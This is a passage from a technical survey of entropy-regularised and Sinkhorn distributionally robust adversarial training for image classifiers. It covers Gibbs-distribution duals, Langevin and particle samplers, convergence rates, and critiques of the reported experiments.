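The first term is the noise-training loss, and the second penalises the variance of the loss under the noise. In the example the variance is 1/3, so the second term is about 1/(6τ). At low temperatures the value falls short of the worst case by about τ ln(2/τ), because spreading the adversary's distribution even slightly away from the end of the interval greatly reduces the penalty from the entropy term.

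For small noise, uniform on an ℓ∞ ball, the same expansion gives an added loss of about

(ε²/6) · ( tr(H) + ‖g‖₂²/τ ),

where g is the input gradient and H the matrix of second derivatives. The first part is the trace term from plain noise training. The second part penalises steep slopes even when the loss is linear, which zero-mean noise alone cannot do.

### Many coordinates

With a linear loss on an ℓ∞ ball, uniform noise is independent in each coordinate, so Z is a product and the added values simply add up:

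Σᵢ τ ln( sinh(uᵢ)/uᵢ ), where uᵢ = ε|gᵢ|/τ.

The table above therefore applies to each coordinate separately. The result for coordinate i depends on the temperature relative to ε|gᵢ|, the change in loss that coordinate can cause, rather than relative to the total change in loss.

Suppose an attack on a CIFAR-10 image can raise the loss by at most 3, with each of the 3,072 colour values contributing equally, about 0.001. At a temperature of τ = 0.1, the added loss is only 0.005, because τ is about 100 times each value's contribution, even though it is small compared with the total of 3. The added loss rises to 0.47 at τ = 0.001 and to 2.1, or 70% of the worst case, at τ = 0.0001.

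The reason is that the divergence adds up across coordinates. Keeping one coordinate in the most harmful tenth of its range adds ln 10 to the divergence. Keeping all 3,072 there adds 7,074 and raises the expected loss by 2.7, which benefits the adversary only if the temperature τ is below about 0.0004. For an ℓ2 ball, τ must likewise be small compared with the worst-case rise in loss divided by the number of dimensions, because nearly all of the ball's volume lies in directions almost perpendicular to the gradient.

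### Uniform noise: the regularised order-infinity problem

Wang and colleagues pose the adversary's problem for the whole data set rather than for a single image. The adversary chooses a coupling γ of the original and perturbed data in which no example moves further than ε, as in the order-infinity form of adversarial training. It also incurs a penalty of τ KL(γ ‖ γ₀), where γ₀ pairs each original image with a point drawn uniformly from the ε-ball around it.

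Both couplings have the same distribution of original images, so the divergence between them is the average, over those images, of the divergence between the two distributions of perturbations. The problem therefore splits into one small problem per image, and training becomes

min over θ of E_P[ τ ln E_ν[ exp( ℓ(z + δ; θ)/τ ) ] ],

with ν uniform on the ball. The hard limit on distance needs no separate treatment, since leaving the ball would make the divergence infinite.

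This is a distributionally robust problem in which the noise is the distribution the adversary departs from. The worst-case distribution spreads each image over its whole ball, with more weight where the loss is higher. Without the entropy term, the adversary can maximise the expected loss by sending each image to a single point. Wang and colleagues prove that the optimal value of the adversary's problem tends to the adversarial risk as τ goes to zero.

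### Gaussian noise: Sinkhorn DRO

A second choice of noise leads to a limit on the Sinkhorn distance, which adds an entropy term to a Wasserstein-type transport cost. This distance is the minimum, over couplings of the two distributions, of the average cost plus κ times the coupling's divergence from a reference measure, where κ is the weight on the entropy term. Wang, Gao and Xie (2021), in *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, train against every distribution within a given Sinkhorn distance of the data.

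Let the cost of a perturbation be ½‖δ‖₂² and let the reference treat all points of space equally. With a price λ on the distance, the adversary's payoff for one image is the average over Q of

ℓ(δ) − (λ/2)‖δ‖₂² − λκ ln Q(δ).

The last two terms combine. Up to a constant, they equal −λκ times the logarithm of Q(δ) divided by a Gaussian density with mean zero and variance κ in each coordinate. The problem is therefore the same as before, with Gaussian reference noise and temperature τ = λκ. The dual problem is

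min over λ ≥ 0 of { λρ̄ + λκ E_P[ ln E_ν[ exp( ℓ(z + δ; θ)/(λκ) ) ] ] },

where ν is the Gaussian and ρ̄ is the Sinkhorn radius plus a constant that depends on κ.

The Sinkhorn ball contains every way of perturbing the data whose average divergence from Gaussian noise is at most ρ̄/κ. When ρ̄ is zero, the ball contains only the data with Gaussian noise added, so Sinkhorn DRO is exactly training with Gaussian noise augmentation. A positive ρ̄ lets the adversary tilt the noise towards high losses.

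For a linear loss with gradient g, the tilted noise is still Gaussian with the same variance, but its mean shifts by g/λ, which is also the WRM perturbation. The worst case is therefore a gradient step plus random noise, much like N-FGSM but with a step along the gradient instead of its sign. The added value is ‖g‖₂²/(2λ), the same as in WRM, so the entropy term does not reduce the adversary's gain here.

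The noise must still be small. Moving the centre by ε while keeping the typical length of the noise at ε requires κ = ε²/d, where d is the number of dimensions. The temperature is then ε‖g‖₂/d, which is the worst-case rise divided by d, as it was for uniform noise.

Unlike a ball, a Gaussian has no boundary, so the formula is finite only if the loss does not grow too fast. In linear regression with squared error, for example, the value is infinite unless λ is more than twice the squared length of the weight vector.

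### Three regimes

Wang and colleagues assume that the input gradient changes at a limited rate, and show that for small ε and τ the entropy-regularised problem behaves like ordinary training with a penalty on that gradient. The form of the penalty depends on whether ε or τ shrinks faster.

| Limit | Added loss, on average over the data | With an ℓ∞ ball |
|---|---|---|
| ε/τ → ∞ | ε times the dual norm of g | ε‖g‖₁ |
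| ε/τ → C | τ ln E_b[ exp(ε g·b/τ) ] | Σᵢ τ ln( sinh(uᵢ)/uᵢ ) |
| ε/τ → 0 | (ε²/(2τ)) Var_b(g·b) | ε²‖g‖₂²/(6τ) |

Here b is drawn uniformly from the unit ball. The penalty is the gradient norm from the linearised adversarial problem when the temperature is low, and the variance of the slope in random directions when it is high. The middle row covers the temperatures in between and matches the other rows at its two ends.

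The theorem guarantees an error that vanishes faster than ε. In the last row, the penalty also vanishes faster than ε, so this guarantee doesn't establish that the error is smaller than the penalty. The proof shows more precisely that replacing the loss by its linear approximation causes an error of order ε², which is smaller than ε²/τ when τ is small.

The limits are also taken with the number of dimensions fixed. For an actual image, the gradient-norm penalty requires each ε|gᵢ|/τ to be large. If the individual |gᵢ| are small, a network with thousands of inputs can be well within the variance regime even at a seemingly moderate ratio of ε to τ.

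### Quadratic regularisation and other penalties

The method works with other φ-divergences too. Quadratic regularisation uses φ(t) = (t² − 1)/2, where t is the ratio of the adversary's density to the noise density. The value is then

min over μ of { μ + τ/2 + E_ν[ max(ℓ(δ) − μ, 0)² ]/(2τ) },

and the worst-case density is proportional to max(ℓ(δ) − μ, 0) under ν. Perturbations with losses below the threshold μ get no weight at all, whereas the Gibbs distribution gives every perturbation some. In the example with losses of 0.1 and 2.3 at τ = 1, the threshold is 0.3. The quadratic adversary always picks the worse perturbation, and the value is 1.80, compared with 1.71 for the entropic one.

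Entropic regularisation has a closed formula, while the quadratic version needs a one-dimensional search for μ but is more stable at low temperatures. At τ = 0.001, the entropic version turns a loss of 2.3 into exp(2,300), which overflows ordinary floating-point numbers. Subtracting the largest loss before taking exponentials prevents the overflow, but one draw can still take nearly all the weight.

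A third choice of φ lets the adversary multiply the noise density by at most 1/α and imposes no penalty below that limit. The value of the adversary's problem is then the average loss over the worst share α of random draws. Robey's approach to probabilistic robustness minimises this average, so that method can also be read as distributionally robust optimisation. The average does not tend to the adversarial risk when α is fixed. Wang and colleagues recommend the entropic or quadratic version because the alternatives they tried weight all the selected perturbations equally.

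These penalties apply to where each image moves, whereas the divergence in the reweight-and-move methods mentioned earlier applies to how much each image counts. Birrell and Ebrahimi (2025), in *Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences*, argue that reweighting suits adversarial training better than penalising departures from a baseline coupling. They added reweighting to existing methods and report improvements under AutoAttack of 1.9% on CIFAR-10 and 2.1% on CIFAR-100. Their experiments support reweighting but don't test entropy over perturbations.

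### How far the entropy term lowers the worst case

The adversary's penalty is never negative, so the regularised value can't exceed the original worst case. Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2022), in *Regularization for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, bound the shortfall for transport costs of the form ‖δ‖ᵖ with finite p. They allow an entropy term in two places, with weight τ₁ in the adversary's objective and weight τ₂ in its budget. Duality merges them into the log-exponential formula with a single temperature,

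τ = τ₁ + λτ₂.

Setting τ₁ to zero gives Sinkhorn DRO. Setting τ₂ to zero leaves the transport budget alone and charges for entropy separately. As both weights go to zero, the shortfall is at most of order

d τ ln(1/τ),

with λ replaced by an explicit upper bound. The core of the proof is a trade-off:

1. Without the entropy term, the adversary can send each image to a single point. A single point has infinite divergence from continuous noise.
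2. Replace the point by the reference noise restricted to a small ball of radius Δ around it. If the loss minus the transport charge changes by at most L per unit of distance, this costs the adversary at most LΔ.
3. The small ball has a probability of roughly Δᵈ under the noise, so the penalty is about τd ln(1/Δ).
4. Setting Δ = τd/L makes the total of order d τ ln(1/τ).

A better proof could not remove the factor d, because in the linear example on an ℓ∞ ball every coordinate falls short by about τ ln(2ε|gᵢ|/τ), and the shortfalls add up. For 3,072 dimensions, and ignoring constants, a total shortfall of 0.1 requires a temperature τ of about 0.0000025.

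The theorem assumes a bounded, convex set of inputs and limits on how fast the loss and the cost change. The average transport cost of the reference noise must also be below the budget. The theorem doesn't cover the order-infinity problem, because its cost jumps to infinity at the edge of the ball. Wang and colleagues prove convergence for that problem but don't give a rate.

Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023) prove that, with high probability, the robust loss on the sample is an upper bound on the true risk, and that this guarantee carries over when an entropy term is added to the adversary's problem. *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (2024) extends such guarantees to general costs and classes of functions, but lists scalable algorithms and a good way to choose the radius as open problems.

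### The weight gradient and the covariance term

Training needs the gradient of the regularised value with respect to the weights. By the chain rule,

∇ τ ln E_ν[ exp(ℓ/τ) ] = E_ν[ exp(ℓ/τ) ∇ℓ ] / E_ν[ exp(ℓ/τ) ] = E_G[ ∇ℓ ],

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. The recipe is to draw perturbations from the Gibbs distribution, treat them as fixed, and take the ordinary gradient of the loss. This is Danskin's theorem for distributions. It holds at every positive temperature because the best Q is unique.

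The Gibbs distribution itself changes with the weights, and one might expect that change to matter. It drops out only because G maximises the expected loss minus the penalty. The expected loss on its own has a different gradient. Since the gradient of ln G(δ) is (∇ℓ − E_G[∇ℓ])/τ,

∇ E_G[ ℓ ] = E_G[ ∇ℓ ] + (1/τ) Cov_G(ℓ, ∇ℓ).

The covariance term measures how changing the weights shifts the adversary's distribution over perturbations. An algorithm that samples from G and omits this term therefore minimises the regularised value, not the average loss of its training samples.

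The difference can be large. In the earlier example of a linear loss on an interval, take ε = 1 and τ = 1, with the slope s as the only weight. At s = 1, the regularised value has a gradient of 0.31 and the expected loss has a gradient of 0.59. The difference of 0.28 is the covariance term. At τ = 0.01 the difference is only 0.01, because the adversary is already near the end of the interval and can barely move any further.

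### Estimating the gradient from random draws

The simplest way to approximate the Gibbs average is to draw m perturbations from ν and weight them by their losses:

wᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ/τ).

The weight update then follows Σᵢ wᵢ∇ℓᵢ. The draws don't depend on the loss, so this method never computes an input gradient.

The estimate is biased because it takes the logarithm of an average. By Jensen's inequality, the average of τ ln( (1/m) Σᵢ exp(ℓᵢ/τ) ) over repeated samples is at most the true value. With one draw (m = 1), the logarithm and exponential cancel, and the method is ordinary noise training. In the example with two perturbations, the estimate averages 1.20 for one draw, 1.46 for two and 1.60 for four, while the true value is 1.71. Wang and colleagues show that the bias shrinks at least as fast as 1/m, under a condition on how the losses spread across the noise.

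Suppose the loss is convex in the weights and training should end within h of the best value. The simple method then needs about 1/h draws per step to control the bias and about 1/h² steps, so its total cost grows like h⁻³. A multilevel estimator reduces this to about h⁻², apart from logarithmic factors:

1. Choose a level k between 0 and L at random, with probability proportional to 2⁻ᵏ.
2. Draw 2ᵏ perturbations. At level 0, compute the gradient at the single draw.
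3. At a higher level, compute the weighted gradient from all the draws, and subtract the average of the two weighted gradients from the first and second halves.
4. Divide the result by the probability of the chosen level.

On average, the differences telescope, so the estimator has the same bias as one that always uses 2ᴸ draws. The differences at high levels are small because both terms use the same draws, which limits the variance. With L = 7, about half of the estimates use one draw, one in 255 uses 128, and the average is about four.

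Halving the error therefore takes about four times as much computation instead of eight. Wang and colleagues obtain the same rates for Sinkhorn DRO with a fixed λ, assuming that the loss is bounded and convex in the weights. A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, and cross-entropy is unbounded. For smooth non-convex losses, the guarantee covers only the entropic version and only ensures reaching a point where the gradient is small. The computation needed to reach a gradient of size h grows roughly as h⁻⁴. If losses range from 0 to B, one draw can have exp(B/τ) times the weight of another, so low temperatures can make the estimates very noisy.

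### The experiments

Wang and colleagues tested the multilevel method on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and Kuzushiji-MNIST (handwritten Japanese characters). They trained a small convolutional network for 30 epochs with radius 0.45, temperature 0.9 and L = 7. The baselines were ordinary training and adversarial training using one or 15 gradient steps. The tests used 15-step PGD attacks and uniform noise, each in ℓ2 and ℓ∞ versions. The regularised network made the fewest errors on all three data sets, and its lead was clearest at large perturbations.

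The comparison does not test against AutoAttack, and its baselines include neither TRADES nor WRM, although the set-up largely follows the WRM paper. The most important omission is a network trained on plain noise, which is the natural control because half of the method's gradient estimates use a single random draw. Without it, we cannot tell how much of the gain comes from the entropy term and how much comes from noise.

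The other two experiments have far fewer dimensions. The cart-and-pole task has four state variables. With a pole twice as heavy, the robust agent scored 394 and the ordinary agent 188. With gravity five times as strong, they scored 418 and 271. In a pricing task with ten input variables, the regularised method beat a robust model trained on single gradient steps in every setting. The unregularised model usually did worse than ordinary training, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of solving its inner problem.

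### Can 128 draws represent the ball?

An MNIST image has 784 pixels. If the loss is linear with equal slopes in all of them, its standard deviation under uniform noise in an ℓ∞ ball is about 2% of the worst-case rise. The highest loss among 128 draws is typically 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, which is about 5% of the worst-case rise. In an ℓ2 ball, it is about 9%. The weighted estimate cannot exceed the highest loss among the draws at any temperature.

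More draws would not have changed much at the temperature in the experiment. If an attack could raise a linear loss by 3, then at τ = 0.9 the exact regularised value would rise by less than 0.01 for either ball. The most harmful of the 128 draws would typically get less than twice the weight of the least harmful. On this estimate, the training is close to plain noise training. However, real losses are not linear over a radius of 0.45, and strong noise may push some images across the decision boundary, where the weighting would have more effect. That could explain part of the reported gain, but it also suggests that plain noise would do well on the same tests.

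Lowering the temperature makes the adversary stronger but harder to sample. It takes roughly exp(KL(G ‖ ν)) draws from ν to get one that looks like a typical draw from G. For the linear loss on the ℓ∞ ball, a temperature that captures 70% of the worst case has a divergence of about 2 per coordinate, so 784 coordinates require about 10⁶⁸⁰ draws. But the best of 128 draws reaches about two thirds of the worst case in four dimensions and a little under half in ten, so random draws are reasonable for the cart-and-pole and pricing tasks.

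The poor coverage in high dimensions comes from the sampling, not the entropy term. The Gibbs distribution at a low temperature is still a precise target, and an attack can use the input gradient to move towards the high-loss region that independent draws almost never hit.

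## Adding noise to every gradient step

Gradient ascent easily finds high-loss perturbations, but it ends at a single peak, and the entropy term requires a distribution of perturbations. Langevin sampling, a method from statistical physics, adds fresh noise after every gradient step. If the noise has the right size, the perturbation keeps moving among high-loss points and spends time in each region in proportion to that region's probability under the Gibbs distribution.

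### The Langevin step

In the penalised form of Sinkhorn DRO, the adversary pays (λ/2)‖δ‖₂² for moving an image by δ, plus an entropy penalty with temperature τ. The Langevin step for this problem is

δ ← δ + α( ∇ℓ(z + δ; θ) − λδ ) + √(2ατ) ξ,

where α is the step size, ∇ℓ is the input gradient at the current perturbation and ξ is a new standard Gaussian vector at every step. The gradient pushes the image towards higher loss, the term −λδ pulls it back towards the original, and the noise adds a variance of 2ατ to each coordinate. The variance is proportional to α because the variances of independent draws add up. Halving the step size doubles the number of steps needed to cover the same distance, so each step should add half as much variance.

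Suppose the loss around a CIFAR-10 image is linear with a gradient of length 6, so a perturbation of length 0.5 can raise it by 3. A penalty of λ = 12 makes the average shift 0.5, and a temperature of about 0.001 gives the noise a typical length of 0.5 too. With α = 1/120, the first gradient step has length 0.05 and the noise added to it has length 0.22. The noise is more than four times as long, but its direction changes at every step, while the gradient steps accumulate.

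At τ = 0 the noise vanishes and the step becomes WRM's inner loop.

### Why the long-run distribution is the Gibbs distribution

Imagine a very large number of perturbations of one image, all following this rule with tiny steps. Let ρ(δ) be their density and let V(δ) = ℓ(z + δ; θ) − (λ/2)‖δ‖₂² be the loss minus the transport penalty. The Fokker–Planck equation describes how the density changes over time:

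∂ρ/∂t = −∇·(ρ∇V) + τ∇²ρ.

The first term on the right moves probability uphill on V. The second spreads it from crowded places to emptier ones, as ink spreads in water. The net flow of probability at any point is ρ∇V − τ∇ρ, and the Gibbs distribution is the one for which this flow is zero everywhere:

1. Setting the flow to zero gives τ∇ρ = ρ∇V.
2. Dividing by τρ gives ∇ ln ρ = ∇V/τ.
3. The density is therefore proportional to exp(V/τ), which is the Gibbs distribution with Gaussian reference noise of variance τ/λ.

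As shown in the previous section, averaging the weight gradients over the Gibbs distribution gives the exact gradient of the entropy-regularised objective, so training with Langevin samples optimises the Sinkhorn DRO objective.

The process is useful even before it converges. An adversary using a distribution Q falls short of the best possible value by τ KL(Q ‖ G), where G is the Gibbs distribution, and the Fokker–Planck flow lowers this divergence at every moment. If the perturbations start as Gaussian noise, the adversary's value therefore starts at the noise-training loss and rises steadily to the entropy-regularised worst case.

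This argument holds only for infinitely small steps. For a linear loss, finite steps multiply the long-run variance by 1/(1 − αλ/2), an increase of about 5% in the example.

### Xu and Zhu's gradient flows

Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Gradient Flow Sampler-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, separate the adversary's problem from the algorithm that solves it. For each training image, the adversary wants to bring a distribution of perturbations as close as possible to the Gibbs distribution in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Steepest descent on this divergence depends on how one measures the distance between two distributions. With the Wasserstein distance of order 2, steepest descent is the Fokker–Planck equation, and taking finite steps gives the Langevin method. Other choices lead to other samplers:

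- The Wasserstein–Fisher–Rao (WFR) distance also lets probability vanish in one place and reappear in another. Several copies of each image, called particles, take Langevin steps and carry weights. Particles with a high V gain weight, and a particle whose weight becomes very small jumps to the position of another.
- The Stein variational method has no random noise in its steps. The particles follow a shared average of their gradients and repel one another, which is meant to keep them spread out.
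- A rejection sampler climbs to the peak of V, draws Gaussian noise around it, and accepts or rejects each draw so that the accepted ones follow the Gibbs distribution. It works only if V is strongly concave, the same condition that WRM needs.

Theory predicts that the WFR flow can converge faster than Langevin sampling, but only from a start that already covers the target distribution reasonably well. Xu and Zhu acknowledge that they cannot verify this for DRO problems. Their weight update also seems to aim at a slightly different target. In the notation used here, it is

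w ← w^(1 − τβ) · exp(βV), followed by rescaling so that the weights sum to one,

where β is a small step size. If the particles already follow the Gibbs distribution, equal weights are correct, but this rule gives more weight to particles with a higher V. It ignores the fact that such particles are already more common. The method may therefore favour high losses more than its stated objective does, which could account for some of its advantage in the experiments.

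### What the noise does in experiments

The clearest demonstration uses two-dimensional data, where the perturbations are visible. Xu and Zhu trained an ordinary network to separate two interlocking crescents of points, froze it, and ran each attack for 300 steps. WRM's perturbations stayed close to the original points. With Langevin steps, the loss minus the penalty first fell and then rose well above its starting value, as many points crossed the decision boundary. The noise had carried them through a region where this difference is lower, which stops plain gradient ascent. The Stein particles bunched together because the repulsion among only a handful of them is too weak. In a separate test on image features, the classifier trained with Stein particles was almost as robust as WRM's.

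They also trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on MNIST. The table shows its error rate under PGD at ℓ∞ radius 0.1. The last column is for the method from the previous section that reweights independent random draws.

| Price λ | WRM, no noise | Langevin | WFR | Reweighted draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.51% | 12.05% | 10.92% | 11.09% |
| 2 | 13.34% | 9.40% | 8.58% | 11.14% |
| 1 | 12.94% | 8.83% | 8.78% | 11.36% |

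Langevin steps give lower error than WRM at every transport penalty, and the gap grows as the adversary gets stronger. With reweighted draws, the error barely changes with the penalty, as one would expect if that method were mostly plain noise training. Noise alone may therefore explain about two points of the improvement over WRM, and following the gradient may explain another two at the lower penalties. The comparison does not include a network trained on plain noise, which would have settled this.

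With eight particles per image on CIFAR-10, an epoch took 711 seconds with Langevin steps and 1,022 with WFR, compared with 195 for WRM and 19 for ordinary training.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested two entropy-based methods, a WFR sampler and a Sinkhorn sampler. Relative to ascent without noise, the WFR sampler raised average accuracy on corrupted images from 79.20% to 81.10%, while the Sinkhorn sampler raised it by 0.2 points. The researchers describe both methods as different ways of sampling from the same kind of worst-case distribution. If the settings matched and both samplers were exact, the two networks should differ only by chance, so the gap suggests that at least one sampler was not very accurate.

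### Wang's two algorithms

Wang (2025), in *Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, uses the same Langevin step and gives two training algorithms with convergence guarantees. The double-loop algorithm works as follows:

1. Pick a training image at random.
2. Run Langevin steps until the distribution of the perturbed image is within a small Wasserstein distance of the Gibbs distribution.
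3. Take one ordinary gradient step on the weights at the resulting image.

The aim is to find weights where the gradient of the objective has a root mean square length of at most ϱ. This takes about ϱ⁻⁴ weight updates. The sampling error also has to be of order ϱ, which takes about ϱ⁻² Langevin steps per update. The total computation is therefore of order ϱ⁻⁶, apart from logarithmic factors, so halving ϱ multiplies it by about 64.

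The single-loop algorithm avoids the long inner run by storing a perturbed version of every training image. For each batch, it moves the stored version of each image by one Langevin step and updates the weights using a running average of the gradients. The perturbations lag behind the weights because, with 50,000 images and batches of 256, the weights change about 195 times between two steps for the same image.

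Wang's introduction gives a rate of ϱ⁻⁴ for this algorithm, but the theorem gives ϱ⁻⁶ · n/b, where n is the number of training images and b is the batch size. The theorem's rate is more reliable because its step-size conditions already imply ϱ⁻⁶ iterations. Under this bound, the single loop reduces the work per update but not the total work. Wang suspects a better analysis could lower the exponent, since ϱ⁻⁴ is the known limit for general problems of this kind.

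The proofs assume that the gradients of the loss change at a limited rate, which excludes ReLU networks. They also assume that the weight gradients have bounded variance and that the Gibbs distributions satisfy a log-Sobolev inequality. The single-loop theorem also assumes a mean-field limit, in which each image has infinitely many particles, so that averages over them are exact, although in practice each image has only a few.

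Wang writes the training problem as minimising the expected loss under the Gibbs distribution. The gradient of this expected loss includes the covariance term from the previous section, but the paper's gradient formula omits it. The algorithms therefore minimise the entropy-regularised value, which is the Sinkhorn DRO objective Wang starts from, and the guarantees make sense for that objective.

Wang compared the single-loop algorithm with WRM-style training on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using ℓ2 attacks. The reference noise has variance κ = τ/λ. On MNIST, Sinkhorn training made fewer errors at every attack strength, with κ = 0.1 best against weak attacks and κ = 1 best against strong ones. On CIFAR-10, κ = 0.01 already improved on the baseline, but with κ = 1 the network could not learn and its accuracy fell to 10%, the same as guessing.

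With these settings, it is unclear whether the sampler came close to its target distribution. Wang tuned the methods to keep perturbations within 4% of the average length of an image, which is about 0.37 for MNIST if pixel values run from 0 to 1. But Gaussian noise with κ = 0.1 has a typical length of 8.9 in 784 dimensions, and samples from the Gibbs distribution should be at least roughly that far from the original image. If the perturbations were as short as Wang intended, the sampler had not come close to its target. If they were longer, plain noise is again the natural explanation to rule out, and the experiments did not include a network trained on plain noise.

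### The dispute over the step size

Wang argues that Xu and Zhu's original convergence proof has a flaw. Their bound on the average squared gradient after S weight updates with step size r has the form

(constant)/(rS) + (sampling error)² + (constant) · rσ²,

where σ² is the variance of the gradient estimates. The original theorem kept r fixed and claimed that about ϱ⁻² updates were enough. With r fixed, however, the last term stays the same size however long training runs, so the criticism is correct.

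A later version of Xu and Zhu's paper fixes the problem by making r proportional to 1/√S. This raises the number of updates to about ϱ⁻⁴ and the total computation from ϱ⁻⁴ to ϱ⁻⁶, the same as for Wang's double loop. Both proofs now use a step size that is constant within a run and smaller for longer runs, although Wang contrasts the original proof's constant step size with a decaying schedule.

Wang's other objection, that Xu and Zhu assume a bound on the variance of the gradients from their approximate sampler, still stands. Wang assumes such a bound only for the exact Gibbs distribution and derives the one for the approximate sampler from the sampling error. This weaker assumption makes Wang's theorem somewhat stronger, but it does not affect the rate.

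### The log-Sobolev condition

WRM's guarantee holds only when the penalty λ is large, which keeps the adversary weak. Wang presents the entropy term as a way to avoid this requirement, because Langevin sampling converges even when V has many peaks. However, convergence can take an enormous number of steps.

A log-Sobolev inequality with constant c states that, for every distribution ρ,

KL(ρ ‖ G) ≤ (1/2c) E_ρ[ ‖∇ ln(ρ/G)‖₂² ].

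The right-hand side measures how strongly probability is still flowing, so the inequality means that a distribution far from the Gibbs distribution must still be changing appreciably. Under the Fokker–Planck equation, the divergence then shrinks at least as fast as exp(−2cτt), where t is the number of steps times α.

Wang proves that the inequality holds whenever the loss varies by less than some number B over all inputs. In the notation used here, the guaranteed rate of decay is

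2λ exp(−4B/τ).

Without the exponential, this is the fast rate of plain Gaussian noise. In the running example, with αλ = 0.1 and B = 3, cutting the divergence by a factor of e takes at most about 2,000 steps at a temperature of 2. But the noise at that temperature has a typical length of 22.6, about 45 times the average shift, and obscures the image. At the example's original temperature of about 0.001, the bound on the number of steps has more than 5,000 digits. The guarantee is therefore useful only at temperatures where the adversary adds little to plain noise.

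Wang also gives a version of the bound for losses whose slope is at most M. As printed, its constant depends on the distance M/λ without dividing it by the noise width √κ. This cannot be right, because changing the units of the input would change the result. If we replace M/λ with M/(λ√κ), which is about 55 in the example, this bound is vacuous too.

These are worst-case bounds, and sampling around an actual image may be far easier. For a linear loss, the exponential factor disappears. Valleys between peaks slow the sampler down, since crossing a valley of depth h takes roughly exp(h/τ) times as long as moving within a peak. At the example's temperature, this factor is nearly 30,000 for a valley only 0.01 deep. Nobody has mapped such valleys around images for large networks, so the mixing time there is unknown.

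### What a few steps produce

Practical attacks take between one and a few dozen steps. For a linear loss, we can calculate their results exactly. The table continues the example, with each perturbation starting as Gaussian noise of variance κ. The last column shows how much of the adversary's best possible gain the attack has reached, after subtracting the entropy and transport penalties.

| Langevin steps | Average shift | Rise in expected loss | Share of the best gain |
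|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 19% |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.81 | 47% |
| 10 | 0.33 | 1.95 | 88% |
| 30 | 0.48 | 2.87 | over 99% |

After ten steps the perturbations are still Gaussian with nearly the right variance, but their mean has moved only 65% of the way to its final value. This distribution is the exact worst case for a weaker adversary, with a penalty about 1.5 times as large and a temperature higher by the same factor. So when the loss is linear, a short run still solves a distributionally robust problem, but with a larger penalty and a higher temperature than the ones chosen.

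Larger steps help. With a linear loss, a single step of size 1/λ from the unaltered image moves the centre all the way and adds noise of variance 2κ, which gives exactly the Gibbs distribution at twice the intended temperature. This equivalence does not hold for a curved loss, where the result is noise spread around wherever the first few gradients lead. Robey trained image classifiers with one to three Langevin steps and left faster-mixing samplers to future work.

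### When a noisy attack counts as distributionally robust training

The derivation shows what an attack must do for its noise to represent an entropy term:

- It adds fresh noise in every step.
- The variance of the noise matches the step size and the temperature.
- It follows the raw gradient and not its sign.
- It treats the boundary of the ball correctly.
- It runs for enough steps to mix.
- Training averages the weight gradients over the samples, without favouring some of them.

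When a hard constraint keeps the perturbation inside a ball, the −λδ term drops out and the reference noise is uniform on the ball. The table shows results for the usual form of PGD, which takes sign steps, with and without added noise.

| Premise | PGD with a random start | PGD with noise in every step |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh noise | No, only at the start | Yes |
| Matched variance | Only for τ = 0 | Yes, at a temperature the settings imply |
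| Raw gradient | No | No |
| Boundary | Adequate for finding a maximum | Approximate |
| Mixing | None, because each run climbs to one point | Unknown |
| Plain averaging | Yes | Yes |

A random starting point alone does not make PGD sample from a Gibbs distribution. With ten steps of 2/255, a radius of 8/255 and constant gradient signs, every starting point ends at the same corner of the ball. If there are several peaks, the share of runs that reach each one depends on how many starting points lead there, not on its height. Suppose 90% of the ball leads to a peak with a loss of 1 and the rest leads to an equally wide peak with a loss of 3. PGD ends at the lower peak nine times out of ten, while samples from a Gibbs distribution at τ = 0.5 would land near the higher peak about 55 times as often as near the lower one. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang and colleagues describe PGD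 with random restarts as sampling from an implicit adversarial distribution. Every randomised attack samples from some distribution, but the connection to the entropy term requires a Gibbs distribution.

Matching the variance is fairly easy because, with raw gradients, any noise standard deviation σ and step size α correspond to a temperature of σ²/(2α). But changing one without the other changes the temperature. Halving the step size at the same σ doubles the temperature, and an attack whose steps shrink as it proceeds samples at a rising temperature unless σ² shrinks in proportion.

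Sign steps cause a more serious problem. For a linear loss, noisy sign steps sample from a Gibbs distribution with a separate temperature for each colour value, |gᵢ|σ²/(2α), where gᵢ is that value's gradient. The colour values with the largest gradients therefore have the highest temperatures, and all colour values are skewed equally towards the side that raises the loss. These temperatures also depend on the network's weights, so the usual weight update no longer follows the gradient of a fixed robust objective. For a curved loss, the vector of gradient signs is generally not the gradient of any function, and no simple formula describes the long-run distribution. Dividing the gradient by its length, as ℓ2 attacks do, also makes the temperature depend on the gradient.

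The easiest unmet premise to repair is the one about the boundary, where projection puts too much probability. On a flat loss the samples should be uniform, but with noise of 2/255 per step and a radius of 8/255, about 15% of the colour values sit exactly at their limits. Noise a tenth as large lowers this to under 2%, but requires steps a hundred times smaller for the same temperature. *Convergence of Reflected Langevin Diffusion for Constrained Sampling* (2025) shows that the continuous process has exactly the right long-run distribution if it reflects off the boundary. *Sampling from a log-concave distribution with Projected Langevin Monte Carlo* (2015) analyses projection after each step, but its proof requires V to be concave. Later work drops this requirement for smooth losses. *Accelerating Constrained Sampling* (2025) cites such an analysis of projected steps by Lamperski from 2021,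 and *Penalized Overdamped and Underdamped Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms for Constrained Sampling* (2022) replaces the boundary with a steep penalty.

Averaging does not require many samples per image, because one exact sample gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient and training already averages over batches and epochs. Averaging several samples per image reduces the variance, but keeping only the most harmful of several runs changes the distribution and therefore the objective.

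The attack that Zhang and colleagues use in training is built on Langevin sampling, adding fresh noise in every step and following the gradient rather than its sign. It departs from the theory by setting the noise and the step size separately, clipping large gradient entries, and projecting onto the range of valid colour values after both the noise and the gradient step. It starts from a uniformly random image, typically at least 16 away from the original in 3,072 dimensions, so a short run may never get close to it.

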